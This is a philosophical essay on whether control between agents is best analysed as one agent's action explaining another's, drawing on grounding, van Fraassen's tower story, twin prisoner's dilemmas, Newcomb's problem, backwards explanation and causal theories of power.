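Jenkins herself later questioned whether dependence is irreflexive, meaning that nothing depends on itself. Dependence must be irreflexive if it is asymmetric. Kovacs reports her example in *What is wrong with self-grounding?* Physicalists think that someone is in pain in virtue of being in a certain brain state. Some of them also think that being in pain *is* being in that brain state. If they are right on both counts, a fact can obtain in virtue of itself.

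Kovacs argues that philosophers want the "in virtue of" relation, usually called "grounding", in order to rank facts by how fundamental they are and to support explanations, and that a relation a fact could bear to itself would be useless for both. Kovacs does not try to find the mistake in Jenkins's example, but thinks that if the example works, nothing deserves to be called "grounding".

Whoever is right, the example could affect control only if one agent's action were the same event as another's. Ann's selling Ben her car and Ben's buying it may be one event. Even then, it seems better to say that their agreeing on a price explains the sale than to say that the sale explains itself and that Ann and Ben therefore control each other. The sergeant's call and the recruit's halt are two events, so the problem doesn't come up there.

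Barnes gives examples of two things that depend on each other. On a broadly Aristotelian view, the property of being an electron depends on there being electrons that have it. But having that property is also part of what it is to be an electron, so each electron depends on the property. One can reject this view of properties, but Barnes finds similar cases in enough other theories that a ban on symmetric dependence would rule out a lot of metaphysics.

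Jenkins, however, sets causal dependence aside, and the sergeant presumably causes the recruit to halt. Her examples closest to control are actions that two people can only do together. Part of what it is for Ann to shake hands with Ben is that Ben shakes hands with Ann, and vice versa. If these are two actions, they seem to depend on each other, but this doesn't look much like control. Jenkins could reply that neither shakes hands *because* the other does, in the relevant sense.

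Barnes also warns against generalizing from the best examples. The best examples of red things are all definitely red, but it would be a mistake to conclude that everything red is definitely red, since some things are borderline. The same warning applies to control. Sergeants and blackmailers are good examples of one-way control, but they don't show that control always runs one way.

Benjamin Schnieder defends the view that "because" is always asymmetric. According to Kovacs, he argues that every true "because" rests on a more basic relation, such as causation or grounding, and that these relations are all asymmetric. His argument covers causal uses of the word, so it applies to "she halted because he called", unlike the debate about electrons. But he assumes that the underlying relations are asymmetric, so his argument gives someone who doubts that causation is asymmetric little reason to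 accept that it is.

Jansson (2016), in *Explanatory Asymmetries, Ground, and Ontological Dependence*, thinks it is reasonable to doubt that explanation always runs in only one direction. Philosophers agree that it doesn't always run both ways, but they don't agree that it never does. For example, many accounts of causal explanation allow for time travel and causal loops, and people who accept those accounts will probably accept circular explanations too. This would affect control if a time traveler advised someone and that advice helped cause the person to advise the time traveler. The problem doesn't arise for agents who stay in their own time.

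Jansson's own proposal accounts for the direction of explanation without assuming any relation that is asymmetric by nature. She starts from Jenkins's 2008 account, on which explaining why something is so means showing what it is a consequence of, and being a consequence takes more than being inferable. Jansson makes this relative to a theory. Explaining one thing by another within a theory requires deriving the first from the second using a principle of that theory. In Newtonian mechanics, deriving a body's mass times its acceleration from the net force on it uses Newton's second law. Deriving the same figure from the fact that it equals 5 × 2 uses only arithmetic, so it is not a Newtonian explanation.

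If Socrates had not existed, it would follow from basic principles about sets and members that no set had him as a member. But to infer that Socrates doesn't exist from the absence of a set containing only him, one must also assume that one's theory of sets is acceptable, for example that it is free of paradoxes. Otherwise, the set might be missing only because the theory is flawed. Jansson thinks this difference between the two derivations is why the set seems to depend on Socrates and not the other way round.

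It is not obvious how to extend this to agents. A theory of drill might include the principle that a recruit halts when, and only when, the sergeant calls "halt". We can use it to derive the recruit's not halting from the sergeant's not calling, or the reverse, without an extra assumption. Adding that recruits *follow* orders would break the symmetry, but only because "follow" already has a direction. Jansson expects a similar solution to work outside logic and mathematics but doesn't attempt one.

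### The tower and the shadow

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, tells a story in which a shadow explains the height of a tower. A visitor is having tea on a terrace in France when the tower's shadow moves toward the table. He complains, and his host, an elderly chevalier, explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and that he made it 175 feet tall because she would have been 175 years old. The height of the tower and the position of the sun determine the length of the shadow.

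That night a housemaid gives the visitor a different explanation. The tower marks the spot where the chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and that is why the tower had to be so high.

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and what counts as an answer depends partly on what the questioner wants to know. If the direction of explanation depends on the questioner's interests, a change of interests should sometimes reverse it. He intends the story as an example of such a reversal.

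The obvious reply is that the chevalier's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. He had that wish before the tower existed. In a graph, the arrows would run from the wish to the tower and from the tower to the shadow, with no loop. Van Fraassen himself describes the new factor as a person's desires.

People often act to get others to do things, so similar cases involving agents are easy to find. A sergeant, for example, calls "halt" to a soldier because he wants her to halt and expects that she will. Someone might say he called "because that gets her to halt," which sounds as if her halting explains his call. If it did, she would control him. But his call would have had the same explanation if she had ignored him and kept marching, and then there would have been no halting to explain it.

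The dependence on interests may still be a problem, even if it never reverses an explanation. Van Fraassen thinks a why-question is always about why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives. "Because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. Likewise, the sergeant's call explains why the recruit halted rather than marching on. It doesn't explain why she halted when the recruit beside her, who heard the same call, marched on. Perhaps she was paying attention and he wasn't.

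If control is explanation and explanation varies with the question, then whether the sergeant controls her seems to depend on who is asking. This is hard to believe, and Jenkins probably wouldn't have believed it either. When a commenter on *I Wanna Have Control* suggested that whether one thing explains another might depend on how people respond to the case, Jenkins wrote that she wanted to "steer well clear" of that view.

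Jenkins can avoid this without rejecting everything van Fraassen says. He holds that context only selects among scientifically relevant factors, and that nothing else can explain anything, whatever the questioner's interests. If two students both copy from a third, no change of interests will make one copier's answers explain the other's. So Jenkins could say that X controls what Y does if and only if X's action correctly answers *some* question about why Y did it. The sergeant would then control the recruit's halting no matter who was asking, and interests would only determine when he was worth mentioning. The drawback is that many more people would count as controllers, such as the officer who persuaded the recruit to enlist.

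## Copies and predictors: control without contact

The sergeant couldn't control the recruit if his voice never reached her. Some decision theorists, who study which choices are rational, think that an agent can also control things she cannot affect. Their main example is what an exact copy of her does in another room.

### Two copies and a million dollars

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her "perfect psychological twin". The two, here called Ada and Bea, sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect.

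| | Bea cooperates | Bea defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Ada $0, Bea $1,001,000 |
| Ada defects | Ada $1,001,000, Bea $0 | $1,000 each |

Ada and Bea each get $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get $1,000 each when they could have had $1 million each.

Now suppose that Ada and Bea are copies of a deterministic computer program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and that they receive the same input. If the program computes a function f and the input is x, Ada and Bea both choose f(x). Unless one of the machines malfunctions, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so the two outcomes in which somebody gets $1,001,000 cannot occur.

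The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about what Ada should do. Sjölander (2026) states the difference compactly in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Let A be Ada's act, U her payoff and E an expected value.

- Evidential decision theory recommends the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), which is her expected payoff given that she does a.
- Causal decision theory recommends the act a with the highest E(U(a)), which is her expected payoff if something set her act to a from outside.

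By the evidential standard, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 to Ada and defecting is worth $1,000. Causal decision theory holds Bea's choice fixed, because Ada can't affect it. If Bea cooperates with probability q, then cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 to Ada, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. So the causal theory recommends defecting, whatever q is.

An evidential decision theorist can recommend that Ada cooperate without thinking that she controls Bea, because Ada's cooperation would be strong evidence that Bea cooperates too. Others go further and hold that Ada does control Bea.

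### Writing on a distant whiteboard

In *Can You Control the Past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an agent like Ada controls what her copy does. Suppose Ada and her copy, Bea, each have a whiteboard and are light-years apart. Ada can make any words she likes appear on Bea's board by writing them on her own, and she can make Bea dance by dancing herself. But if someone offered her ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, she would fail, because Bea would be trying every trick she tried.

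The argument relies on compatibilism, the view that someone can choose freely even if earlier events settled what she would choose. Ada's program and input settle what she writes, but Carlsmith thinks it is still up to her. Bea is bound to write the same thing, so he concludes that what Bea writes is up to Ada too. He calls this control "acausal" and doesn't think it involves Ada sending out some undiscovered force. He also distinguishes controlling something from changing it, because Ada's choice doesn't replace one message on Bea's board with another.

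Updateless decision theory uses "control" in a similar way. In this theory, an agent chooses a single plan for all the observations it might make, without taking account of what it has actually observed. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* models the world as a program with no inputs, whose code completely determines its output, and the agent as a smaller program inside it. The agent still has something to control, because it doesn't yet know what it will choose and can make "I choose option 1" true by choosing option 1. This also makes true whatever follows logically from that statement. For example, if the world contains a second program that always gives the same output as the agent, the agent's choice settles that output too. Nesov calls this "ambient control" because the agent exerts it from no particular place.

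Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory starts from a relation they call subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336, and if the sum had been different, both displays would have been different. A coincidental match doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output, and imagines everything that depends on the function changing with it. So when Ada imagines cooperating, she imagines Bea cooperating too, and she cooperates.

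This involves an odd kind of counterfactual. Logic fixes the value of f(x), just as it fixes the value of a sum, so the value is the same in every possible world and Lewis's method of comparing worlds does not help. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals the main drawback of their view. They point out that mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory.

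On Lewis's standard reading, by contrast, Bea's choice does not depend on Ada's. Suppose both in fact cooperate. In the closest world where Ada defects, a circuit in her machine misfires, but Bea's machine works normally, so Bea still cooperates.

If Ada controls Bea in Carlsmith's sense, Bea also controls Ada, since Bea can put words on Ada's board by the same method. Carlsmith accepts this, writing that each copy is the other's puppet and then that, more truly, neither is a puppet. But in *I Wanna Have Control*, Jenkins assumes that control is asymmetric, and she uses a very similar pair of agents to argue against the counterfactual account. Either Carlsmith has found a case of mutual control, or the relation he has found is not the one Jenkins is trying to define.

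### One computation, run twice

Bea cooperates because she runs a certain program on a certain input, and the program outputs "cooperate" for that input. Ada's choice is not part of this explanation. If someone had smashed Ada's machine just before she chose, Bea would still have cooperated, and for the same reasons. Ada and Bea are like the two students who copied their exam answers from a third. A shared source explains both choices, so on the explanatory account neither agent controls the other.

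Structural equations make this easy to see. Sjölander writes ":=" where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. The equations for the two copies are

Ada := f(x)

Bea := f(x)

It follows that Ada's choice equals Bea's, and equality is symmetric. But neither choice appears on the right-hand side of the other's equation. To represent someone forcing Ada to defect, we replace the first equation with "Ada := defect" and leave the second unchanged. So an outsider could make the two choices differ by forcing Ada's, although Ada cannot make them differ by trying. If Bea were a puppet wired to Ada's movements, the second equation would be "Bea := Ada", and forcing Ada to defect would make Bea defect too, so Ada would control Bea but not vice versa.

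Soares thinks that copies should cooperate, but agrees that neither controls the other in cases like this. In *Notes on "Can You Control the Past"*, Soares imagines playing a stag hunt with Carlsmith. In this game, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing. The two would recognize the game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. Soares writes that the calculation would control both of their actions, but "neither of us controls the other player". If they instead had to draw pictures that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably draw different ones, because their drawings would depend on many details that they don't share.

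One could reply that the shared source here is a computation Ada herself is running, whereas in the exam case it was another student. When Ada weighs up the payoffs, she is working out f(x), and Bea cooperates because f(x) comes out as "cooperate". So Ada's own reasoning seems to explain what Bea does.

Decision theorists talk about control in some cases of a shared source and not in others. In the "smoking lesion" problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. They advise the agent to smoke, because the lesion isn't running her decision procedure and refraining would do nothing for her health. They treat copies differently because an agent's copies share her decision procedure.

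But "Ada's own reasoning" can mean two things. It can mean the process in her machine, which begins when the input arrives and ends when she chooses. Bea's choice doesn't depend on that process. Or it can mean the mathematical fact that f(x) is "cooperate". This fact helps to explain Bea's choice, much as a fact of arithmetic helped to explain why the friend lost his bet about birthdays. But it isn't something Ada did, since it would be a fact even if nobody had ever run the program, and Jenkins's account requires the controller's *actions* to explain the controllee's.

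One could argue that Ada is the computation, not the machine that runs it. Soares holds something like this about exact copies who have seen exactly the same things. He considers them one person in two places, and takes "you" to refer to both. On this view, the output of f may well be Ada's action, but it is equally Bea's, because Ada and Bea are the same agent. Ada then has no second agent to control. The argument for control works only if we treat Ada and Bea as one agent when asking whose reasoning explains the choice, but as two when asking who controls whom.

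Yudkowsky and Soares are not committed to the shared source. They say in a footnote that they posit a function that both agents implement only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead describe the agents as depending on each other. That description fits the spinning dancers, each of whom would fall if the other let go, better than it fits Ada and Bea, because Bea would manage without Ada.

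### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already prepared the opaque box and gone home. He put the million in it if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

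Given that she takes one box, her expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Given that she takes both, it is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Evidential and functional decision theorists therefore recommend taking one box. Causal decision theorists reply that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

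Taking one box can have the higher expected payoff even when the chooser doesn't control the predictor. If the predictor is right with probability R, one box has the higher expected payoff whenever R is greater than 0.5005, and nobody would say that the chooser controls a predictor who does barely better than a coin toss.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) describes people who take one box as assuming that choice and prediction depend on each other counterfactually, in a symmetrical way that ignores the direction of time. If such dependence were enough for control, the predictor would control the chooser just as much as she controls him. But he has only put money in a closed box or left it empty. She can't see inside, so what he did gives her no reason to choose one way rather than the other.

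On the explanatory account, the answer depends on how the predictor makes his predictions. Neal argues that a moderately good predictor would need no exotic technology and could rely on statistical patterns in data such as people's ages and course grades. In that case, facts about the chooser's past explain the prediction and also help to explain her choice. These facts are another shared source, so neither the prediction nor the choice controls the other. Neal recommends taking both boxes in such cases.

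Neal also insists that the chooser must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. If she did her thinking beforehand, it could causally influence the prediction, and there would be no puzzle about how she controlled it. Neal reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks the chooser has in effect decided before the prediction, and that her later deliberation only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion.

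Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction, and Neal concludes that even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. The explanatory account implies that the simulated chooser controls what the predictor does, since he puts in the million because she took one box. But this is ordinary control that runs forward in time, and it doesn't follow that the original chooser controls the predictor.

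Soares compares the original chooser to a calculator. Suppose someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, Soares uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which involves checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that the later calculation caused the bet. Similarly, Soares thinks the opaque box is full because "The Algorithm" takes one box, and that it would be a bit weird to attribute this to him in particular.

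### Tidying up for tomorrow's visitor

All of this assumes that a later choice cannot explain an earlier prediction. Jenkins came to doubt that assumption. Jenkins and Nolan (2008), in *Backwards Explanation*, argue that people seem to explain earlier events by later ones all the time. They give three examples:

- I am tidying my flat because my brother is coming to visit tomorrow.
- The scarlet pimpernels are closing because it is about to rain.
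- The volcano is smoking because it is going to erupt soon.

Jenkins and Nolan argue against various attempts to show that the real explanation in each case is something else, such as my belief that he is coming, the damp air or the rising magma. They conclude only that anyone who offers a theory of explanation must either allow backwards explanation or give a convincing reason for leaving it out.

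Suppose a later event can explain an earlier action. If I am tidying because my brother is coming tomorrow, it seems equally true that the predictor filled the box because the chooser was going to take only that one. In both cases, someone acts on an expectation about what someone else will do later. The chooser's action then explains the predictor's, so on the explanatory account she controls him. My brother also controls my tidying, perhaps without knowing about it. Jenkins could accept this because she thinks control can be unintentional. The predictor doesn't control the chooser in return, because the hidden money doesn't explain her choice. Together, Jenkins's views about control and explanation seem to lead to Carlsmith's conclusion that people can control the past, but without the mutual control that she rejects.

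Law (2020), in *Freedom and Explanation*, defends a principle that makes this result less strange. According to the principle, a fact is currently beyond an agent's control if nothing about her current behavior explains it in any way. Law thinks the past is normally beyond our control because what we do now doesn't explain it. If the chooser's action did help to explain the prediction, the principle would not imply that the prediction was beyond her control. It wouldn't imply that she controlled it either, since it states only a necessary condition for control.

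Backwards explanation can also lead to loops. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in one box if he predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing both full. Suppose she sees the million and takes only that box. His putting it there partly explains her choice. If her choice also partly explains why he put it there, each action helps explain the other. Law is willing to allow explanatory loops, and suggests that explanation may be asymmetric only when it is direct. Jenkins would have to deny that this is a loop or give up the asymmetry of control.

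Fry (2015), in *Backwards Explanation and Unification*, argues that backwards explanations are "brittle" because they fail if the later event doesn't occur. Suppose I tidy up the day before my brother is due to visit, but he misses his train. Then it isn't true that I tidied because he was coming the next day. Whatever made me tidy was there whether or not he would catch the train. Fry thinks this brittleness is part of the reason people don't accept backwards explanations about the actual world, though they are possible for certain systems.

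The point applies to a predictor who is right 99% of the time. When he fills the box for someone who then takes both, her taking only one box can't explain what he did, because it never happened. Yet he examined her, reached his conclusion and filled the box just as he does when he is right. Presumably the same kind of thing explains his action in every case, and it can't be the later choice.

Jenkins and Nolan could answer that every explanation fails if what it cites never happened. "The recruit halted because the sergeant called" is false if the sergeant never called. That is true, but the recruit would have kept marching without the call, whereas the missed train makes no difference to yesterday's tidying. But Fry's objection works only against predictors who can be wrong. If a predictor could not be wrong, there would be no case in which he filled the box and the chooser took both.

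The volcano example raises a different problem. Rising magma produces both the smoke and the eruption, so if the eruption explains the smoke, a later event can explain an earlier one even when they share a source. Suppose Bea chooses an hour before Ada. Perhaps Bea cooperates because Ada is going to, in which case Ada controls Bea. But it is hard to believe that Ada could gain control of Bea by choosing later. A defender of the explanatory account who wants to allow backwards explanation would do better to accept the tidying example but deny that the eruption explains the smoke.

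### One word for two relations?

Much of the disagreement about copies seems to be about wording. Both sides can agree that no signal passes between the rooms, that the choices match, and that Ada can get words onto Bea's board by writing them on her own board. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suspects that they would quickly end up debating the best way to talk.

If so, "control" refers to two relations. The first holds between an agent's decision and whatever follows from it, given how the world works. It is useful to someone deciding what to do, and it is often mutual. The second holds when one agent's action explains another's, and only the second bears on freedom and blame. Having a copy doesn't make Bea less free. If she and Ada each robbed a bank, no prosecutor would charge Ada with Bea's robbery, but one might well charge a blackmailer who had made Bea do it.

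The dispute about Newcomb's problem is harder to explain as a difference in how people use words. Soares thinks the whole question is how to evaluate the counterfactuals. Suppose the chooser took one box and found the million. A causal decision theorist thinks she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Soares thinks that if she had taken both and the predictor reasoned accurately, she would have found the opaque box empty. Soares accepts that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a legitimate objection to this view. It wouldn't be legitimate if the two sides merely used words differently.

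Soares tries to settle the matter by dividing the problem into cases. If the prediction is accurate, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If it is inaccurate, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,001,000. Weighting the cases by 0.99 and 0.01 gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as before. Soares argues that the rival theories all combine cases in the same way, so they must differ on what to do when the predictor is accurate. But a causal decision theorist can reject this division because the case the chooser is in depends on what she does. Once the million is in the box, she makes the prediction accurate by taking one box and inaccurate by taking both.

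If her choice also explains the prediction, the chooser controls the predictor in Jenkins's sense as well as Carlsmith's. Fry's objection gives good reason to think her choice doesn't explain it when the predictor is fallible. In that case, she has excellent evidence about what the predictor did but no control over it in Jenkins's sense.

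## Does explanation do the work, or something beneath it?

The recruit halted because the sergeant called "halt", not the other way round. Presumably something makes this so. She heard his call before she moved, weeks of drill had taught her to obey it, and he could punish her if she didn't. Andrew, the first reader to comment on *I Wanna Have Control*, asked why an account of control should appeal to explanation rather than to differences like these.

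Andrew argued that X's actions can explain Y's, without Y's also explaining X's, only if the two differ in some other relevant way. If there is such a difference, an account of control should cite it. Anyone who is sure that the difference exists but can't say what it is should admit that nobody has yet worked out what control is. He concluded that the appeal to explanation was at most "a step towards an explication".

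The first step is hard to resist. Suppose two parade grounds are alike in what everyone hears, wants, does and would do, but on one the calls explain the movements and on the other the movements explain the calls. It is hard to see what this difference could consist of. Jenkins rejects only the second step.

### Orders, threats and wires

This is because she suspects the underlying differences vary from case to case. The recruit halts because she accepts the sergeant's authority. A banker pays a blackmailer because he fears what the blackmailer will publish. Suppose a surgeon has run a wire into Ben's brain, so that whenever she presses a button he feels an overwhelming urge to raise his hand, and raises it. Ben needn't accept her authority, fear her or even know that she exists. Authority, fear and an electric current have little in common except that each can make one agent's action explain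 another's.

When Andrew pressed her, Jenkins described control as a "role property" with a set of familiar "realizer properties". A role is what something must do to count as a certain kind of thing, and a realizer is whatever does it in a given case. Being a poison, for example, is a role. Arsenic interferes with the enzymes that cells use to produce energy, while carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen. Despite their different chemistry, both are poisons because of what they do to people. It would be a mistake to refuse to define "poison" until someone had found a chemical feature that all poisons share.

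Stamatiadis-Bréhier, in *Grounding Functionalism and Explanatory Unificationism*, uses a general definition of this relation. A property P realizes a property Q if and only if, for some role R:

- Q is the property of having a property that occupies R, and
- P is a property that occupies R.

For control, R is the role of making X's action explain Y's. Q is control itself, the property of having some property that plays this role. In the sergeant's case, the property that plays this role is P, being someone whose orders the recruit has learned to obey.

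Social scientists have found that the realizers differ in ways that support Jenkins's suspicion. According to *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article on theories of power, someone who complies because of a threat or a promised reward doesn't change their mind about what they ought to do, and stops complying if nobody can observe them. Someone who accepts another person's authority complies even when unobserved, because they think complying is right. A persuaded person also acts when unobserved, because they now think the action is in their own interests. A manipulator doesn't ask for compliance, and may simply hide information or remove options.

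In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge considers the ability to use force, access to resources and collective acceptance as possible general bases of power. He argues that none of them provides a stable causal capacity that works the same way across social conditions. He is writing about power, which people can have without using it. But if no single capacity lies behind power, it would be surprising if one lay behind control.

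### Recognizing a new case

Andrew wasn't satisfied. Suppose people come across a new case that has nothing significant in common with earlier ones, and all agree, independently and without hesitation, that one agent's actions explain the other's. Suppose also that their agreement isn't what makes them right. Andrew thought this would be remarkable. Jenkins granted this, but wasn't sure why it mattered. She expected any new case people recognized to have one of the familiar realizers, as the first threats sent by text message did.

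This doesn't cover new realizers. Someone hearing about Ben's wire for the first time may never have come across anything like it, but will probably see at once that the surgeon is in control. The comparison with poison suggests a better answer. A toxicologist who finds that an unfamiliar berry kills every mouse that eats it can classify the berry as poisonous before knowing anything about its chemistry. Similarly, Ben's hand goes up when the surgeon presses the button and stays down when she doesn't, and lifting his hand for him doesn't affect the button. That is good evidence that her pressing the button explains his raising his hand, even if the case doesn't resemble an order or a threat.

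Andrew could then propose that these tests reveal the common factor he was asking for. But the tests can't be applied to two agents whose actions necessarily match. If one of those agents can still control the other, the tests are evidence of control rather than what control consists of.

Jenkins didn't answer the thread's final comment, which raised two questions. How did people come to classify the familiar realizers? And why should control be the role, rather than the "moderately disjunctive" property of having one realizer or another? If control is the disjunctive property, then X controls what Y does if and only if Y obeys X's order, or gives in to X's threat, or acts on an urge that X has produced with a wire, and so on.

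But "obeys" and "gives in to" already contain the idea of explanation. Suppose the sergeant calls "halt" just as the recruit sees a snake in front of her. She stops because of the snake and doesn't hear him. She did what he ordered, but he didn't control her. To exclude this case from the list, we must add the requirement that she halted because of his order. A defender of the list could try to replace "because" with physical details, such as the sound reaching her ear and setting off a trained response. But the details would differ for every kind of control, and only their explanatory role would determine which of them belonged on the list.

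If the list included every possible realizer, it would fit exactly the same cases as the role, and we would still have to ask whether control *is* the list or the role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whom Stamatiadis-Bréhier quotes in a similar context, objected that the instances of a disjunctive property need not resemble one another. Stamatiadis-Bréhier replies that the realizers resemble one another in playing the same role. This reply helps Jenkins more than it helps a defender of the list, because it relies on the role to explain what the realizers have in common.

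The realizers still matter because someone deciding whether to blame the banker or Ben would want to know how the control worked, not just that one person's action explained another's. The banker could have refused and faced the scandal, whereas Ben may have been unable to resist his urge.

### Explanation as a role

Jenkins later gave a functional account of explanation itself in "Romeo, René, and the Reasons Why", where explaining something means showing what it is a consequence of. If explanation is a role too, control has two layers. On the parade ground, the sergeant controls the recruit because his call explains her halting, and it explains this because it caused her to halt. In other cases, something other than causation might play the explanatory role. Jenkins can therefore agree with Andrew that explanation always depends on something else, while denying that it always depends on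 the same thing.

Others have proposed similar structures. Overton (2012), in *Explanation in Science*, argues that explaining is a single relation, which rests on causation in some cases and on modeling or argument in others. Stamatiadis-Bréhier defines grounding, the "in virtue of" relation, as whatever relation supports noncausal explanations. The link between a pain and a brain state and the link between a set and its members are both grounding if they support such explanations, even if they have nothing else in common.

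Jenkins keeps the job description for control to a single item, with no requirements about timing, rank or intention, because a long description tends to exclude good candidates. Peter Menzies, for example, defined causation by a list of common beliefs about it, including that causes come before their effects and that both are events. Stathis Psillos objected that this ruled out several coherent kinds of causation.

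A short description may also leave too much unexplained. Nickel's *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have To Be?* (2008) discusses a moderate view on which no substantive account of explanation holds in every domain. If that view is right, Andrew could complain that Jenkins has only replaced his question about what unites cases of control with one about what unites cases of explanation. Stamatiadis-Bréhier answers the same complaint by arguing that we can know there are successful explanations of a certain kind without having a complete theory of them. That seems right, and it is enough to justify using explanation in an account of control, but it doesn't show that the account is fundamental.

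Explanation might have nothing beneath it. Kitcher thought causal relations reflect how we reason, so that explanation comes first and causation second. Some philosophers sympathetic to this approach think noncausal explanations need only a simple pattern of argument: P if and only if Q; P; therefore Q. This pattern alone can't show which agent controls the other, because it works just as well with P and Q swapped. Kitcher looked for the direction in the whole system of explanations, not in a single argument. But Jenkins, who didn't want explanation to depend on people's responses, would probably not want it to depend on their habits of reasoning either.

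### The causal account

An order works through sound, a threat through fear, and Ben's wire through a current, and all of these are causes. If every realizer of control is causal, then causation is the common factor Andrew was looking for, and the explanatory role adds nothing. Another commenter, Robbie, proposed this causal account of control, in which what matters is whose actions *cause* the other's.

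Robbie supported the causal account with a case about the mind. Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain produces some mental states that have no effects of their own. Frank Jackson once defended this view of certain conscious experiences. Suppose it is true of pain, and someone touches a hot stove. Events in her nervous system cause both the pain and the movement of her hand, but the pain doesn't cause the movement. Robbie thought that on this view mental states would still explain bodily behavior, but we wouldn't say that they *controlled* it. If so, explanation isn't sufficient for control, and the causal account gives the right answer.

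Jenkins replied to Robbie's other points but not to this one. She could question whether the idle pain explains anything. If the same events cause the pain and the movement, the pain is like a falling barometer, which is good evidence that a storm is coming but doesn't explain the storm. "She pulled her hand away because it hurt" sounds true, perhaps because most people assume that pain has effects. Someone who became convinced that it has none might well stop accepting the sentence, or take it as a loose way of referring to what happened in her nerves.

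Jenkins could also point out that a pain isn't an agent, so her account doesn't apply to it. That reply is weaker, because if explanation without causation isn't enough for control within a person, we would want to know why it should be enough between two people.

### Power as causation

Political scientists had considered the causal account half a century earlier. In 1953 Herbert Simon proposed that "A has power over B" means that A's behavior causes B's. He took causation to be asymmetric, so power was asymmetric too. But he needed to explain where the asymmetry came from, and part of his answer used equations.

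Let c be the sergeant's call and m the recruit's movement. One pair of equations is

c = halt

m = c.

The first equation determines c without the second, but determining m takes both, so c comes before m in the causal order. The difficulty is that another pair has the same solution and the opposite order:

m = halt

c = m.

As with the copied exams, we can choose between the two pairs by intervening. If a colonel tells the sergeant to call "about turn", c changes, "m = c" still holds, and the recruit turns about. If a corporal takes the recruit by the shoulders and turns her around, the second pair implies that the sergeant's call will change to match, but it won't. So the first pair is the right one. *Herbert Simon's Causality*, an essay on this part of his work, describes his framework as identifying causal structure "through intervention and invariance".

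*Interpersonal Power* counts Dahl among those who followed Simon in defining power by causation, but Dahl was more cautious. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right, which they do. Most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have made them do it. But a policeman who orders the traffic to turn, when most of it would have gone straight ahead, clearly has power over the drivers. Dahl sees why someone would call the first case mere association and the second causation, but he declines to equate power with causation because he thinks the philosophical problems about causation have no generally accepted solutions. His measure uses probabilities instead, though it also requires a "connection" between the two people, which seems to reintroduce something like causation.

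In 1975 the political scientist Jack Nagel narrowed the causal definition to the effects of A's *preferences* on B. This helps with people who comply before anyone asks them to. A shopkeeper may pay a gang that has not yet said or done anything to him, because he knows what it wants and what it could do. Nagel's definition covers this case because the gang's preferences cause the payment, but Simon's requires the gang's behavior to cause it. The explanatory account has the same difficulty as Simon's because it also refers to the controller's actions.

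The causal approach did not settle what power is. *Interpersonal Power* reports that by 1966 March had concluded that the concept was superfluous, and that Nagel's narrower version led to little further progress. The article suggests that causal models may reveal little about how a cause produces its effect. This resembles Andrew's complaint about explanation. We can know that the blackmailer's letter caused the payment and still want to know how it did so.

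Causation may not be a single thing either. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis writes that causal relations are "many and various". He thinks someone who watches a boot send a football through the goalposts may be acquainted with *a* causal relation, but not with *the* causal relation. If he is right, someone who defines control by causation will also have to say what unites these relations, and may end up describing a role that many different relations can fill. Balzer (1992) kept causation in a formal theory of power but made it one of four basic notions, along with behavior, intention and preference.

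### Where explanation and causation come apart

tsvibt gives a reason to prefer explanation. One could define words such as "makes" and "determines" precisely in terms of causality, but this would narrow them and lose some of the sense of "control". When the walker says that their desire for ice cream is in control, they may mean that they are choosing actions by whether those actions lead to ice cream, and that this path does. tsvibt adds that explanation in general need not be about causality.

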